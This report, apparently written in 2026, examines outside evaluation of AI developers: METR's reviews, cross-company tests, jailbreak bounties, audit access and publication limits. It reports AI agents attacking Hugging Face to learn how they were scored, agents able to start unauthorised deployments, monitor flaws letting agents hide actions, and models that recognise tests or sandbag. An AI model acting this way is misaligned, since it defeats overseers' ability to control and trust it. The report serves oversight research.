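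The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's finding that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR could see this partly because it had scores for unreleased Anthropic models. It estimated that progress in capabilities more broadly had sped up by a factor of about two (range 1.3 to 3), and its best guess was that AI accounted for about 80% of the increase.

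Some of the supporting evidence is weak. Employees who used the best internal model reported being about 12 times as productive on average, but METR got that figure from informal Slack polls and interviews. METR had criticised Anthropic's own survey earlier in the year, partly because people are poor at answering such questions.

The figures don't quite settle whether this contradicts Anthropic's August claim. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but describes the investigators as colleagues, thinks the company has already crossed its threshold, according to thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. But Anthropic's report described the situation in mid-July, and two of the internal models that METR considered finished training after that. The threshold also concerns acceleration caused by AI. If the rate of progress has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI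 alone would have raised the rate to about 1.8 times its earlier level. So Anthropic could have been right in July and close to wrong by October, or it could already have crossed the threshold, depending on how one reads its definition.

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. In his statement, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he promised new safety and security measures and Anthropic's own analysis, including where the company stands against its policy. He also accepted that Anthropic's heavy redactions make METR's work harder to check. The redactions removed most of the reasoning behind the 80% figure, so outsiders mostly have to trust METR on the point that matters most for the threshold.

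### Seventeen recommendations to OpenAI

The outside review of OpenAI's retraining experiment on gpt-oss was much narrower, because the company limited recommendations to those it could carry out within 14 business days using data it could obtain. It gave reviewers a draft paper, a description of the training data, and transcripts from an earlier run of the experiment on another model, o4-mini. It also held a one-hour question session, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025).

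METR (2025) made 17 recommendations and afterwards judged which of them OpenAI had carried out:

| Type of recommendation | Made | Carried out | Not fully carried out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drawing out the model's abilities | 7 | 5 | 2 |
| Additional tests | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| Safeguards | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Other information | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Total | 17 | 8 | 9 |

OpenAI was more willing to improve the experiment it was already running than to add new tests, which isn't surprising with a release approaching. It counts nine of METR's recommendations as adopted, one more than METR does. The extra one is probably the request for clear criteria for calling a model's abilities "High", the level at which OpenAI requires stronger safeguards. OpenAI lists it as implemented, while METR calls it partially addressed.

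The totals for all reviewers are harder to reconcile. OpenAI counted 22 recommendations, 12 of which the reviewers marked as urgent, and says it acted on 11, including 9 of the urgent ones. METR made 17, including 6 urgent ones. Subtracting METR's figures from OpenAI's leaves the other reviewers with more urgent recommendations (six) than recommendations in total (five), so the two organisations must have grouped or classified the items differently. A single public list with a reply to each item would prevent this confusion.

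The most important dispute was about criteria. OpenAI first said that it makes these decisions through a "holistic process" that considers test results, threats and safeguards together. There is a fair argument for using judgement, since a single test can be misleading. When METR raised the matter again, OpenAI said it had set thresholds for biological and chemical risk in advance. But it didn't share the thresholds, the reasons for them, or how it had registered them, so an outsider can't tell whether the company applied a standard or chose one after seeing the results.

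METR's advice improved the evidence on ProtocolQA, a test of finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. An older OpenAI model had already beaten experts on the other three biology tests, so ProtocolQA could decide whether a model counted as "High". METR asked for more checks on it. The earlier version had overestimated what models could do, which made OpenAI's models look more dangerous rather than safer. OpenAI reran them all on a corrected version, and gpt-oss scored below the median expert, who got 42%.

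### Four companies at once

Unlike these reviews, which all began with something a developer had written, METR's *Frontier Risk Report* began with METR's own question of whether AI agents inside four large developers could escape their companies' control. METR assessed this between 16 February and 16 March 2026, partly from non-public information about how the companies used their models.

According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the agents plausibly had both a motive and the ability to start a small unauthorised deployment. It seems very unlikely that any of the four companies would have opened a report on itself with that finding. Reviewers of a developer's draft tend to focus on the risks the developer thought of, while an evaluator who chooses the question can look for others. But because no company had a draft to correct, it's harder to trace what any of them changed as a result.

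### Tests by a rival

In summer 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models. Each ran its own safety tests on models the other had already released, and switched off some outer safeguards on its own models so that the other could finish its tests. They published the results in August in two reports, both titled *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic–OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*.

OpenAI found that Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 were good at following a developer's instructions when a user tried to override them, but less resistant to jailbreaks than its own o3 and o4-mini. On questions designed to provoke false statements, the Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the time, while OpenAI's models refused less often and gave more false answers.

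Which behaviour is better depends partly on the measure used. Suppose one model refuses 70 of 100 questions and gets 15 of the other 30 wrong, while another answers 95 and gets 45 wrong. The first makes a third as many false statements, but half of its answers are wrong, compared with 47% for the second. Each company could honestly report the figure that favours its product. Exchanging tests at least lets the public see both behaviours.

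Anthropic found that o3 behaved as well as or better than its own models on most tests. It was more critical of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which cooperated with simulated requests for help with drug synthesis and planning terrorist attacks. The favorable result for o3 is reassuring about Anthropic's fairness, since the company had a commercial reason to report the opposite.

Rivals have the skills and computing power that most outside evaluators lack, but this exercise had limits. Each company had developed its tests on its own models, and OpenAI warned against treating the results as an exact comparison. Each also knew that the other would publish findings about it, which might have encouraged politeness. Both had released newer models by the time the reports appeared. OpenAI said one of these, GPT-5, had improved on several of the weaknesses, but because of the timing, outsiders can't tell how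 much the exchange contributed.

### Open invitations to find flaws

A developer can also invite anyone to attack its system. Anthropic did this in February 2025 with its constitutional classifiers, which are filters that check a model's inputs and outputs. In an earlier private exercise, 183 people had spent over 3,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak for a prototype. Anthropic then put a newer version online for a week. Of the 339 people who took part, four got past all eight levels, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

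The comparison isn't exact, because the prototype refused too many harmless questions and Anthropic made the newer version less strict. Still, anyone who knew only about the 3,000 hours would have been too confident in the product customers could use. Anthropic ran another bounty programme on an updated version before it used the classifiers to protect Claude Opus 4 that May.

Most people who find a flaw weren't invited to look for one, and have to work out whom to tell. Longpre and colleagues compared 12 reporting systems and found that they had between 7 and 53 fields. People who send reports want a form short enough to finish, but those who receive them want detail, because "Claude" could mean any of several models, versions and settings, reached through a website or inside another company's product.

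Longpre and colleagues built FLARE-AI to reduce this burden, after consulting 49 experts at 32 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. A reporter first answers a few questions about the type of flaw, and the form then shows only the relevant fields, six of which are compulsory. The reporter can download the finished report and send it personally, or have the system send it to several developers and public databases at once. This should get flaws to the right people faster, but a company can still ignore a well-organised report. The comparison covers the design of reporting systems and provides little information about how often companies fix the flaws people report.

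Some researchers worry that a company will punish them for testing its models. Terms of service often ban what testing requires, such as trying to get a model to produce harmful content. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues asked developers for two promises. The legal one is not to sue people who do research in good faith and report flaws responsibly. The technical one is not to suspend their accounts, since a suspension can end a project as effectively as a lawsuit.

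Criminals may claim to be researchers to get the protection of a safe harbour. A company could deal with much of this by judging people on what they did, such as whether they reported the flaw and avoided harming anyone, or by letting universities vouch for them in advance. Possessing sexual images of children is a crime whatever the reason, so a researcher who saves one as evidence may be breaking the law even if the developer has promised a safe harbour. Only one of the 12 reporting systems gave guidance on this, and FLARE-AI adds some.

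### Do companies improve after an audit?

The clearest measurement comes from face analysis and predates today's language models. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii that guessed a person's gender from a photograph. All three made far more mistakes on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men. Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test later that year on the same photographs, added two companies that the first audit hadn't named, and published the results in *Actionable Auditing* (2019).

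| Company | Named in first audit? | Error on darker-skinned women, first audit | Error, second audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Megvii | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% |

All three companies named in the first audit released new versions within seven months and improved most on the group with the highest error rates. Amazon and Kairos, which sold similar products and could have read the audit, still had high error rates. This suggests that companies respond much more to criticism of their own product than of a competitor's. It also counts against METR's decision to discourage comparisons between companies in its *Frontier Risk Report*.

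The evidence has two weaknesses. Raji and Buolamwini had no earlier results for Amazon and Kairos, so those companies may also have been improving from a worse starting point. The named companies also knew what kind of photographs the auditors used, so some of the gain may not carry over to other faces. Still, retesting with the same method is more informative than counting accepted recommendations, because it can show whether the product changed and not only that the company did something. Reviewers of AI safety reports could retest more often, for example by rerunning a test on the next model and publishing both results.

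### The Hugging Face investigation

Hugging Face disclosed an attack on its systems on 16 July 2026. Four days later, OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). The first public account of the failure therefore came from the victim, not the developer or any evaluator.

According to METR's *Updates*, on 28 July METR published its views on what outsiders would need to investigate such an incident, including which questions they should answer, what access they might require, and how they should share the findings. Its own report followed on 26 August. METR's *Featured Research* page labels the investigation a partnership. The investigators needed OpenAI's cooperation because outsiders can't study the agents' reasoning without the developer's records. That reliance left them less independent than an accident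 inspector who can seize evidence.

METR reported that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack on a company during a test. It also looked into why they attacked, and thought they were mainly trying to understand how the scoring worked rather than to steal the answers.

The agents' motive affects what a developer should fix. Moving the answers somewhere safer would help against agents that want to steal them, but it would do much less about agents that will attack anything that might tell them how they are being graded. But motive is the hardest thing to establish, because investigators have to interpret what the agents wrote, and a second team reading the same records could reasonably disagree.

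OpenAI has since allowed more scrutiny before anything goes wrong. In October, after three weeks of testing, a METR employee and a Redwood Research employee reported several previously unknown weaknesses in its internal monitoring. A METR employee had done the same at Anthropic in March.

### Agreeing on the test in advance

Psychologists who keep criticising each other's evidence can use a method called adversarial collaboration. They design a study together and say beforehand what each side expects to find, often with a neutral colleague as referee.

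Gary Latham and Miriam Erez had published conflicting results on whether people work harder towards goals they helped to set than towards goals assigned to them. They designed joint experiments with Edwin Locke as mediator, and reported them in *Resolving Scientific Disputes by the Joint Design of Crucial Experiments by the Antagonists* (1988). Much of the conflict came from how each had assigned the goals. Erez had told people curtly what to achieve, while Latham had given them reasons. Neither had thought this part of the method was important, and an ordinary review of either paper could easily have missed it.

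Adversarial collaboration doesn't always end an argument. Daniel Kahneman, who did much to popularise the method, used it with his critic Ralph Hertwig, with Barbara Mellers as arbiter. Kahneman and Hertwig still disagreed about what some of the results meant, but readers could see what each had predicted.

In most reviews of AI developers, the developer gathers its evidence and writes its conclusion before the reviewer objects. METR complained that Anthropic never gave even a rough idea of how much misbehaviour, or what kind, would count against its claim that Opus 4.6 had no dangerous goals. Without that, Anthropic can call each new example minor while METR calls it worrying, and neither is clearly wrong. The argument over whether Anthropic has crossed its acceleration threshold has the same cause, and would be much easier to resolve if the two had agreed beforehand on the measure, the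 dates, and how to separate the effect of AI from everything else.

METR asked Anthropic to make more predictions about its models' performance in advance, and proposed that OpenAI share its risk thresholds with the public or outside reviewers before running any test that uses them. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* sets out questions for future assessments about developers' incidents, agents' ability to cause serious harm without being caught, and how much AI is speeding up research.

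A developer has less reason than a psychologist to agree on a test in advance. Latham and Erez each risked some embarrassment, while a developer that commits to a threshold may have to delay a product. An agreed test can also miss dangers that neither side thought of. For example, nobody planning OpenAI's cybersecurity evaluation seems to have expected 700 agents to attack Hugging Face. Agreement in advance is therefore most useful for claims that a developer already plans to make, and people still need the freedom to look for problems nobody anticipated.

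## What access and time does an evaluator need?

Evaluators can look for unexpected problems only in the parts of a system they can reach. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) argued that outsiders were getting too little access to do the job properly. With black-box access, an evaluator sends inputs to a model and reads its outputs. With white-box access, the evaluator can examine everything inside the model, and grey-box access covers the range between. Casper and colleagues add "outside-the-box" access to data, documents and records about how the developer built the model and how people use it. At the time, the publicly known outside audits of leading closed models had relied on queries and a few general documents.

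Not every evaluation needs the deepest access. How much an evaluator needs depends on the claim she wants to check.

### What each kind of access can settle

Anyone who can use the released product can check what it does. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) proposes black-box access as the minimum for any audit, partly because the results of black-box tests reflect how the system behaves in practice. If a chatbot gives a tester working instructions for an attack, the developer can't refute that with internal documents. The tester learns much less from a refusal, because either the model may lack the knowledge or a filter may have blocked the answer.

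To check a claim that a model *can't* do something, an evaluator needs a version with its safeguards off, like the one OpenAI gave SecureBio for its tests of GPT-5.6 Sol.

Even without safeguards, a model might deliberately fail a test. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that an evaluator who can read the model's reasoning traces has a better chance of telling this apart from a real lack of capability. The traces can reveal deliberate failure but can't rule it out, because a model might underperform without writing down why.

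Some claims are about how rarely a model does something. If a model gives a particular dangerous answer once in 10,000 attempts, an evaluator who samples 1,000 answers has less than a 10% chance of seeing it, and would need about 30,000 samples for a 95% chance. An evaluator with access to log-probabilities, which record how likely the model was to produce each next piece of text, can calculate how often the answer would appear without having to sample it. This works when the evaluator can specify the answer's wording in advance, but less well for harm that could take many forms.

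An evaluator needs permission to fine-tune the model to test whether extra training could bring out a dangerous ability. This test matters most if customers can also fine-tune the model or download its weights, because a criminal could then do the same. Casper and colleagues classify fine-tuning as white-box access, but Charnock and colleagues classify ordinary fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data as grey-box. The grey-box label makes sense because a company can offer this kind of fine-tuning through an interface without handing over the weights.

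Claims that a model has no hidden trigger are very hard to support without white-box access to its weights and activations (the values it computes as it works). Suppose somebody has trained a model to misbehave whenever it reads a certain sequence of three words. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, there are 125 trillion possible sequences, and an evaluator who tried a million every second would need about four years to try them all. With white-box access, she can calculate how small changes to the input would affect the output and use this to guide her search. Failing to find a trigger this way doesn't prove that there isn't one, but it is much better evidence than failing to find one by guessing.

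Even complete access to a model won't reveal everything about how the developer made it. METR learned from questioning Anthropic, not from testing the model, that training might have put pressure on Claude Opus 4's written reasoning. An evaluator would also need the training data to confirm that a model had never seen her test questions. Training records are therefore a separate kind of access, not just the highest level, and an evaluator may need them to check a claim that doesn't require the weights.

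### Do auditors find more when they can see inside?

Casper and colleagues explain which techniques each kind of access allows, but an available technique may not be very useful. Researchers have since tested how useful these techniques are with auditing games, a method that Samuel Marks and others used in 2025. In an auditing game, researchers train a model to have a hidden behaviour, and an auditor tries to discover it.

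In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 such models, whereas earlier studies had offered only a handful. They started with Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model, and gave each copy one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering its users, opposing AI regulation, or secretly favouring a particular country. They trained half the models on conversations that demonstrated the behaviour and half on documents that described it. They then used one of two methods to train each model not to confess.

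The auditor was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It could always chat with the target and usually had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it had to make ten guesses, and it succeeded if any of them was right. Sheshadri and colleagues ran the auditor 16 times on each model with each set of tools.

| What the auditor had | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
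| Chat, plus simple black-box tools | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Chat, plus a helper model that gets the target to continue raw text | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus a helper model that gets the target to write the user's messages | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus a helper model that starts the target's answers for it | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus a white-box tool that pushes the target's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The five white-box tools raised the auditor's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession. The rate stayed at about 34% on models that had learned from conversations. With the stronger training against confession, tools that had helped on easier models often made the auditor do worse.

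This will disappoint anyone who expected internal access to make hidden behaviour obvious. But the auditor sometimes failed to use good evidence from a tool, so a stronger model or an experienced human team might get more from the same tools. Several of the researchers work at Anthropic, which has an interest in whether outsiders need its weights, but the researchers have released the 56 models for others to check.

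The best black-box tools also did things that an ordinary chat window doesn't allow, such as making the model write the user's side of a conversation. The results are therefore weak evidence that a customer account is enough for evaluators. They suggest that a developer could help evaluators a great deal by letting them control the input format, without revealing the weights.

Comparisons like this can also overstate the value of white-box tools. *Pando* (2026) points out that a white-box tool may seem to help when the auditor could have got the same information by asking better questions. In its tests, prompting did at least as well as every white-box method when the model explained its own behaviour accurately. Internal access helped only when a tool isolated the features the model's decision depended on.

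Which tools help an evaluator also depends on the type of hidden behaviour. *How to train your model organism* (2026) reports tests on clinical models with planted biases. All three white-box tools helped the auditor find racial bias, but one of them made age bias harder to find. Black-box auditing tended to work better on models that put their bias into words more often (correlation 0.79).

All these experiments used planted behaviours, and *Would this change your answer?* (2026) warns that tools which find planted behaviours may not find those that arise naturally. The experiments therefore don't refute Casper and colleagues. Internal access is probably most valuable when a model won't or can't describe what it is doing, but even then current tools are too unreliable for an evaluator to count on.

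### Models that recognise a test

Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of real tasks, but recognises 80% of tests and always behaves well in those. Evaluators will see it misbehave in only 2% of their samples, because it behaves as it normally would in only a fifth of the tests. If the developer and ten outside organisations all use equally recognisable tests, they will all get about 2%. Their agreement will look like strong confirmation, even though they have all underestimated the rate fivefold.

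An evaluator's independence from the developer doesn't help with this, because the error comes from the model. Outsiders can help if their tests look more like real work. Reasoning traces also help, because an evaluator can exclude the tests that the model recognised as tests and measure its behaviour in the rest. In this example, that would give the true figure of 10%. The correction fails if the model recognises tests without mentioning it in its reasoning.

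Test results are difficult to interpret when a model suspects an alignment test, as GPT-5.5 often seemed to do in Apollo Research's tests. OpenAI reports that the model scored 100% on both versions of a question-and-answer test and 99.6% on another task. With scores that high, it must also have answered correctly in nearly all the samples where it showed no suspicion. That is somewhat reassuring, unless it had suspicions that it didn't write down. Charnock and colleagues report that Apollo raised a similar concern about Claude Sonnet 4.5, which might have shown a low rate of deception because it was aware of being tested.

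Records of ordinary use may be the best evidence about a model's ordinary behaviour, since they contain no test for the model to recognise. Only the developer has those records, so outside-the-box access can again matter more than access to the weights. OpenAI's guidance for outside evaluators leaves open how they should test what a model tends to do, as opposed to what it can do.

### Time and documents

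The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI requires the companies that sign it to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access. It describes three standards that could count as appropriate but doesn't spell out what they mean in practice. Charnock and colleagues propose a level of access to match each one:

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time | Standard in the code |
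|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Queries, checkpoints, a version without refusals, reasoning traces, filters on or off | System prompt, sensitive topics in the training data, safeguards and how well they work, brief statements about internal tests | At least 20 business days | "Best practice" |
| AL2 | Adds fine-tuning, log-probabilities, sampling controls and filter scores | Adds settings and a detailed account of internal test methods | At least 20 business days | "The state of the art" |
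| AL3 | Adds activations, gradients and the filters themselves | Adds a breakdown of the training data and full internal reports | More than 20 business days | "More innovative" |

This is Charnock and colleagues' own reading of the code, and they accept that others may read it differently. They think developers could offer AL2 today. That seems right, because companies have already provided most of its features at one time or another. For example, OpenAI and Anthropic have given the British and American government institutes several versions of their filters, along with the scores the filters produced. As of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator that had tried white-box access to a closed model.

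Even evaluators with good access may not have time to use it. Those who tested Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release had about a week, a quarter of the 20 business days that the code treats as appropriate for most evaluations. By that measure, the tests didn't even meet AL1. In one to three weeks, evaluators can run tests they already have and find obvious faults, but they usually can't design new tests or repeat ones that went wrong.

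Giving evaluators more time may delay a release. The developer may also keep changing the model in the meantime, so that the evaluator reports on a version that nobody will use. A sensible compromise would be to let evaluators develop their tests on an early checkpoint and then repeat the most important ones on the final version. OpenAI made this possible with o3 by giving outside assessors access to both versions.

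Documents can save some of that time, since an evaluator who knows what the developer has already tried can concentrate on what it missed. But their value varies a lot. OpenAI once gave METR a statement that METR's findings didn't contradict the company's internal results. This was better than nothing, but METR couldn't check it without seeing the results. A full set of reports and transcripts would let an evaluator look for mistakes, if she had time to read them.

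The AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 standard tries to set minimum conditions for third-party evaluation. As *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) summarises it, evaluators need at least open-ended queries and ideally access to the model's internals. They also need enough computing power to explore and repeat tests, enough time to be thorough, and freedom to choose the scope, the methods and how to present the results. The standard recommends that developers share system prompts, internal test results and known weaknesses where relevant.

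Charnock and colleagues object that AEF-1 doesn't say concretely when an evaluator needs each kind of access. A developer and an evaluator could easily disagree about whether a week was enough. A fixed rule of 20 business days will be too long for some tests and too short for others, but any reader can check whether a developer followed it.

### The developers' side

Developers have good reasons to be careful about giving outsiders access to their models. In February 2023 Meta gave approved outside researchers access to LLaMA, a model it hadn't released publicly, and the full weights then appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) use this as an example of accidental exposure in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, published by the defence think tank RUSI.

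More limited access can also reveal trade secrets. A competitor can use a model's answers to train a copy of it, and log-probabilities can reveal details of its design, such as its size. Evaluators who work with several companies may unintentionally pass knowledge between them. The developer's staff also have to supervise the evaluators and answer their questions, often in the busy weeks before a release.

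Hurel and colleagues held three workshops and consulted 39 experts to rate these risks. They consider permission to change a model's internals the most dangerous kind of access, because someone could use it to insert a hidden trigger or remove safeguards. They rate queries and evaluation results as the least risky overall, though not harmless. The ratings are rough, since some of the threats are still hypothetical and many of the real cases in the paper didn't involve an evaluator. Google, itself an AI developer, supported the project.

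Charnock and colleagues recommend keeping a model's weights in a secure enclave, a protected computing environment where an evaluator can analyze the model but can't export it. Casper and colleagues argued for a similar arrangement in 2024. By their account, evaluators can still use every white-box technique the paper lists and lose only the ability to copy the model. This would resolve much of the conflict between access and secrecy, though Charnock and colleagues caution that the technology needs to become more efficient for very large computations.

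Most of the other measures are standard practice in computer security. Evaluators would log in with hardware keys, and their accounts would expire automatically. The developer would screen them and record their sessions. Contracts would require evaluators to destroy data after the work, report any breach, and tell the developer about dangerous abilities within a set number of hours. The contracts could also protect evaluators who do research in good faith.

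Recording an evaluator's sessions could undermine the tests. Casper and colleagues warn that a developer who knows an evaluator's questions can change the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault. The developer could reduce this risk by letting only its security staff, and no one who trains models, read the logs.

Testing can also endanger outsiders. In 2026, faulty set-ups in several evaluations let AI models reach real companies' systems. The RUSI measures don't directly address this, because the paper covers people who misuse access or make mistakes, not models that misbehave. Evaluators and developers also need to make sure that a test environment is cut off from the internet before they put a capable model in it.

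### Who can run the tests at all?

Some evaluators depend on others to run a test at all. Adan and colleagues studied this dependence in 12 African evaluation projects from 2022 to 2025. They distinguish control over design (who decides what to test and how to score it) from control over infrastructure (who supplies the computing, data, money and model access, and can withdraw them).

African teams led the design of eight of the projects, but only two of those teams also controlled their infrastructure. Sunbird AI in Uganda, which studied speech recognition, used a grant to pay for about 20 hours on powerful AI chips. The South African SAfriSenti project, which analysed sentiment in text, used university hardware and rented cloud services, with no outside funding. Adan and colleagues rated only these two as highly independent. They rated IrokoBench, a benchmark for African languages that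 relied on five separate short-term sources of computing, as "partial".

Adan and colleagues acknowledge that this result follows partly from their definitions, because they count the ability to run and repeat tests as part of independence. They also treat a grant as under the evaluator's control, but not free credits from a provider, because the provider can withdraw them. Sunbird's high rating depends on that distinction, although grants run out too. Still, control over design alone never gave an evaluator more than partial independence in these cases.

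None of the five benchmarking projects documented access to models before release, so their evidence came too late to influence a release. They also didn't document access to the internals of closed models. None of the eight evaluations that involved an African evaluator documented all of AEF-1's minimum conditions, although Adan and colleagues say few academic evaluations anywhere would.

A shortage of money doesn't fully explain this. Adan and colleagues also examined three joint tests by an international network of government institutes, most of them from rich countries. In each test, the institutes in charge also ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results. Two members, Kenya and Canada, have no record of running a model in any of the three tests. It is unclear from the published reports whether they wanted to.

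Kenya's role grew after the February 2025 exercise, in which its staff annotated and analysed answers in Kiswahili. By July they were designing new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, but the leading institutes ran those tasks and scored them with their own tools. The automated graders were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Kenyan staff were best placed to notice the mistakes in Kiswahili but had little control over the grading software.

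Adan and colleagues recommend that every participant in a joint test get direct access to the models, lead at least one part of the work, including its scoring, and be able to keep using the tasks and tools afterwards. Sunbird used 20 hours of computing, so this may not always be expensive. To repeat its phishing tests on next year's models, Kenya's institute would mainly need an account that stays open after the exercise ends and permission to correct the grader.

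## Who decides what evaluators may publish?

An evaluator with all the access she needs may still have no right to share her findings. This affects how far readers should believe the reports that appear. Suppose five outside groups test a model, the developer can block any of their reports, and one favourable report comes out. Readers can't tell whether the other four groups were also satisfied or the developer blocked their reports. They should discount the favourable report, as they would a developer's best result from three runs.

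If readers know that five groups tested the model, they can treat the four missing reports as a warning. Similarly, if the developer can cut passages, a single report may seem reassuring only because its worst findings were removed. Readers can adjust for this if the evaluator can say that something is missing and whether the cuts seemed reasonable.

Some secrecy is justified. The public doesn't need instructions for getting past a safeguard, and details of how a company trains its models would be valuable to competitors. But information a company considers crucial intellectual property can also be relevant to a model's risks, according to a person who described the negotiations to Reuters.

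Practice varied even for a single evaluator. METR (2025) read both the full and redacted versions of Anthropic's sabotage report, and said in its October 2025 review that the redactions were justified on balance. For the *Frontier Risk Report* the following spring, METR wrote a private report for each of the four companies, and each company then approved which of its non-public information METR could disclose.

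### Two researchers at OpenAI

On 21 July 2026, the day after OpenAI concluded that its own agents had probably attacked Hugging Face, one researcher from METR and one from Redwood Research began a three-week pilot inside OpenAI. They tested the system that monitors its agents for misbehaviour. They could see internal code and documentation and talk to some of the technical staff. OpenAI employees accompanied them on site, and they worked on company devices that never left the premises.

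The two evaluators found several weaknesses, including one that could have let agents hide many of their actions from the monitor. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary on 22 October, about ten weeks after the pilot ended, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI had the right to redact sensitive information, and the evaluators couldn't independently disclose what it had redacted. OpenAI told them that it had fixed all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified this.

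The pilot probably improved OpenAI's monitoring, but outsiders learned much less from it, since they can't tell how serious the remaining problems are or whether the fixes work. According to UA.News' *Evaluators find OpenAI monitoring system vulnerabilities*, the evaluators said they hadn't intended the pilot to provide full public transparency and expect to be more open in future. It is sensible to wait until a company has fixed a weakness before publishing details of it. After that, the case for secrecy is weaker, although a detailed description of a monitor might still help someone evade it.

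The investigation of the Hugging Face attack had more generous publication terms but very little time on site. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the three investigators initially had two days at OpenAI and spent six there in total. The agents' 70,000 messages and files came to almost 4,000 per investigator per day on site. The investigators therefore gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. One investigator, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that these agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand. Still, the public had a detailed report by 26 August, two months before the summary of the pilot.

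### The promise of employee-like access

On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for slower progress in AI and proposed embedded evaluators as the first step. That day Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised that his company would do the same, and spoke of "employee-like access".

Apollo Research made the case for such access later that month in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). The paper argues that testing a finished model shortly before release couldn't have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face attack, because the problem arose much earlier in development. A company may use a model internally long before releasing it, and a model that worked against the company could interfere with the training of its successor. The danger also depends on things no test of the model can measure, such as whether the company's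 monitors cover everything its agents do and how staff respond to a warning.

This is a strong argument for letting evaluators in early, but "employee-like" doesn't specify what they should see, because a salesperson and a safety researcher have very different access. METR proposed a clearer standard in October, that evaluators should ideally have the same code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions.

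### Three dismissals

OpenAI dismissed the safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang before either company had announced an agreement with a nonprofit evaluator. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026) reported the dismissals on 2 October.

Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack. In a post reproduced in The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that the only reason OpenAI gave for firing him was the way he had communicated with METR. He said the company never put this in writing or told him which communication it meant. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote. He believes OpenAI fired him because he had warned for months that it was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think.

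Balesni said that OpenAI told him he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies. In a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, published on 8 October, the three researchers wrote that he had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them. They also urged the company to keep its promise to let outside monitors in, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

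OpenAI replied the next day in a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*. It said the three had violated clear policies on sensitive information, and that its investigation had found a breach of trust beyond what their letter described. It denied that the firings had anything to do with raising safety concerns. It also said many of its researchers work productively with outside safety organisations and that it was finalising contracts with assessors.

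Outsiders can't judge who is right, because OpenAI hasn't published what it found. Employers often have good reasons to keep such details private. The researchers may also have shared something they shouldn't have while doing work that required them to share a lot.

The dismissals could affect evaluations whoever is right. According to CNBC, Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that OpenAI would search their personal phones for messages to outsiders. That is one side's account, but people plausibly became more careful after seeing three colleagues dismissed. Evaluators depend on employees volunteering information, and employees who fear for their jobs have a reason to say as little as possible.

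### Anthropic's agreement with METR

In the second week of October, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. A person familiar with Anthropic's talks told Reuters that the company became more open as they went on. On 14 October METR publicly proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff and timely publication, and be open about redactions and limits on access. Anthropic announced its agreement with METR the next day.

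Anthropic can't veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or the company's practices. It can require METR to remove information that falls into narrow categories defined in advance, and METR can say publicly that it considers a redaction excessive, as long as it doesn't reveal what was removed. Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with the six METR staff as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risks.

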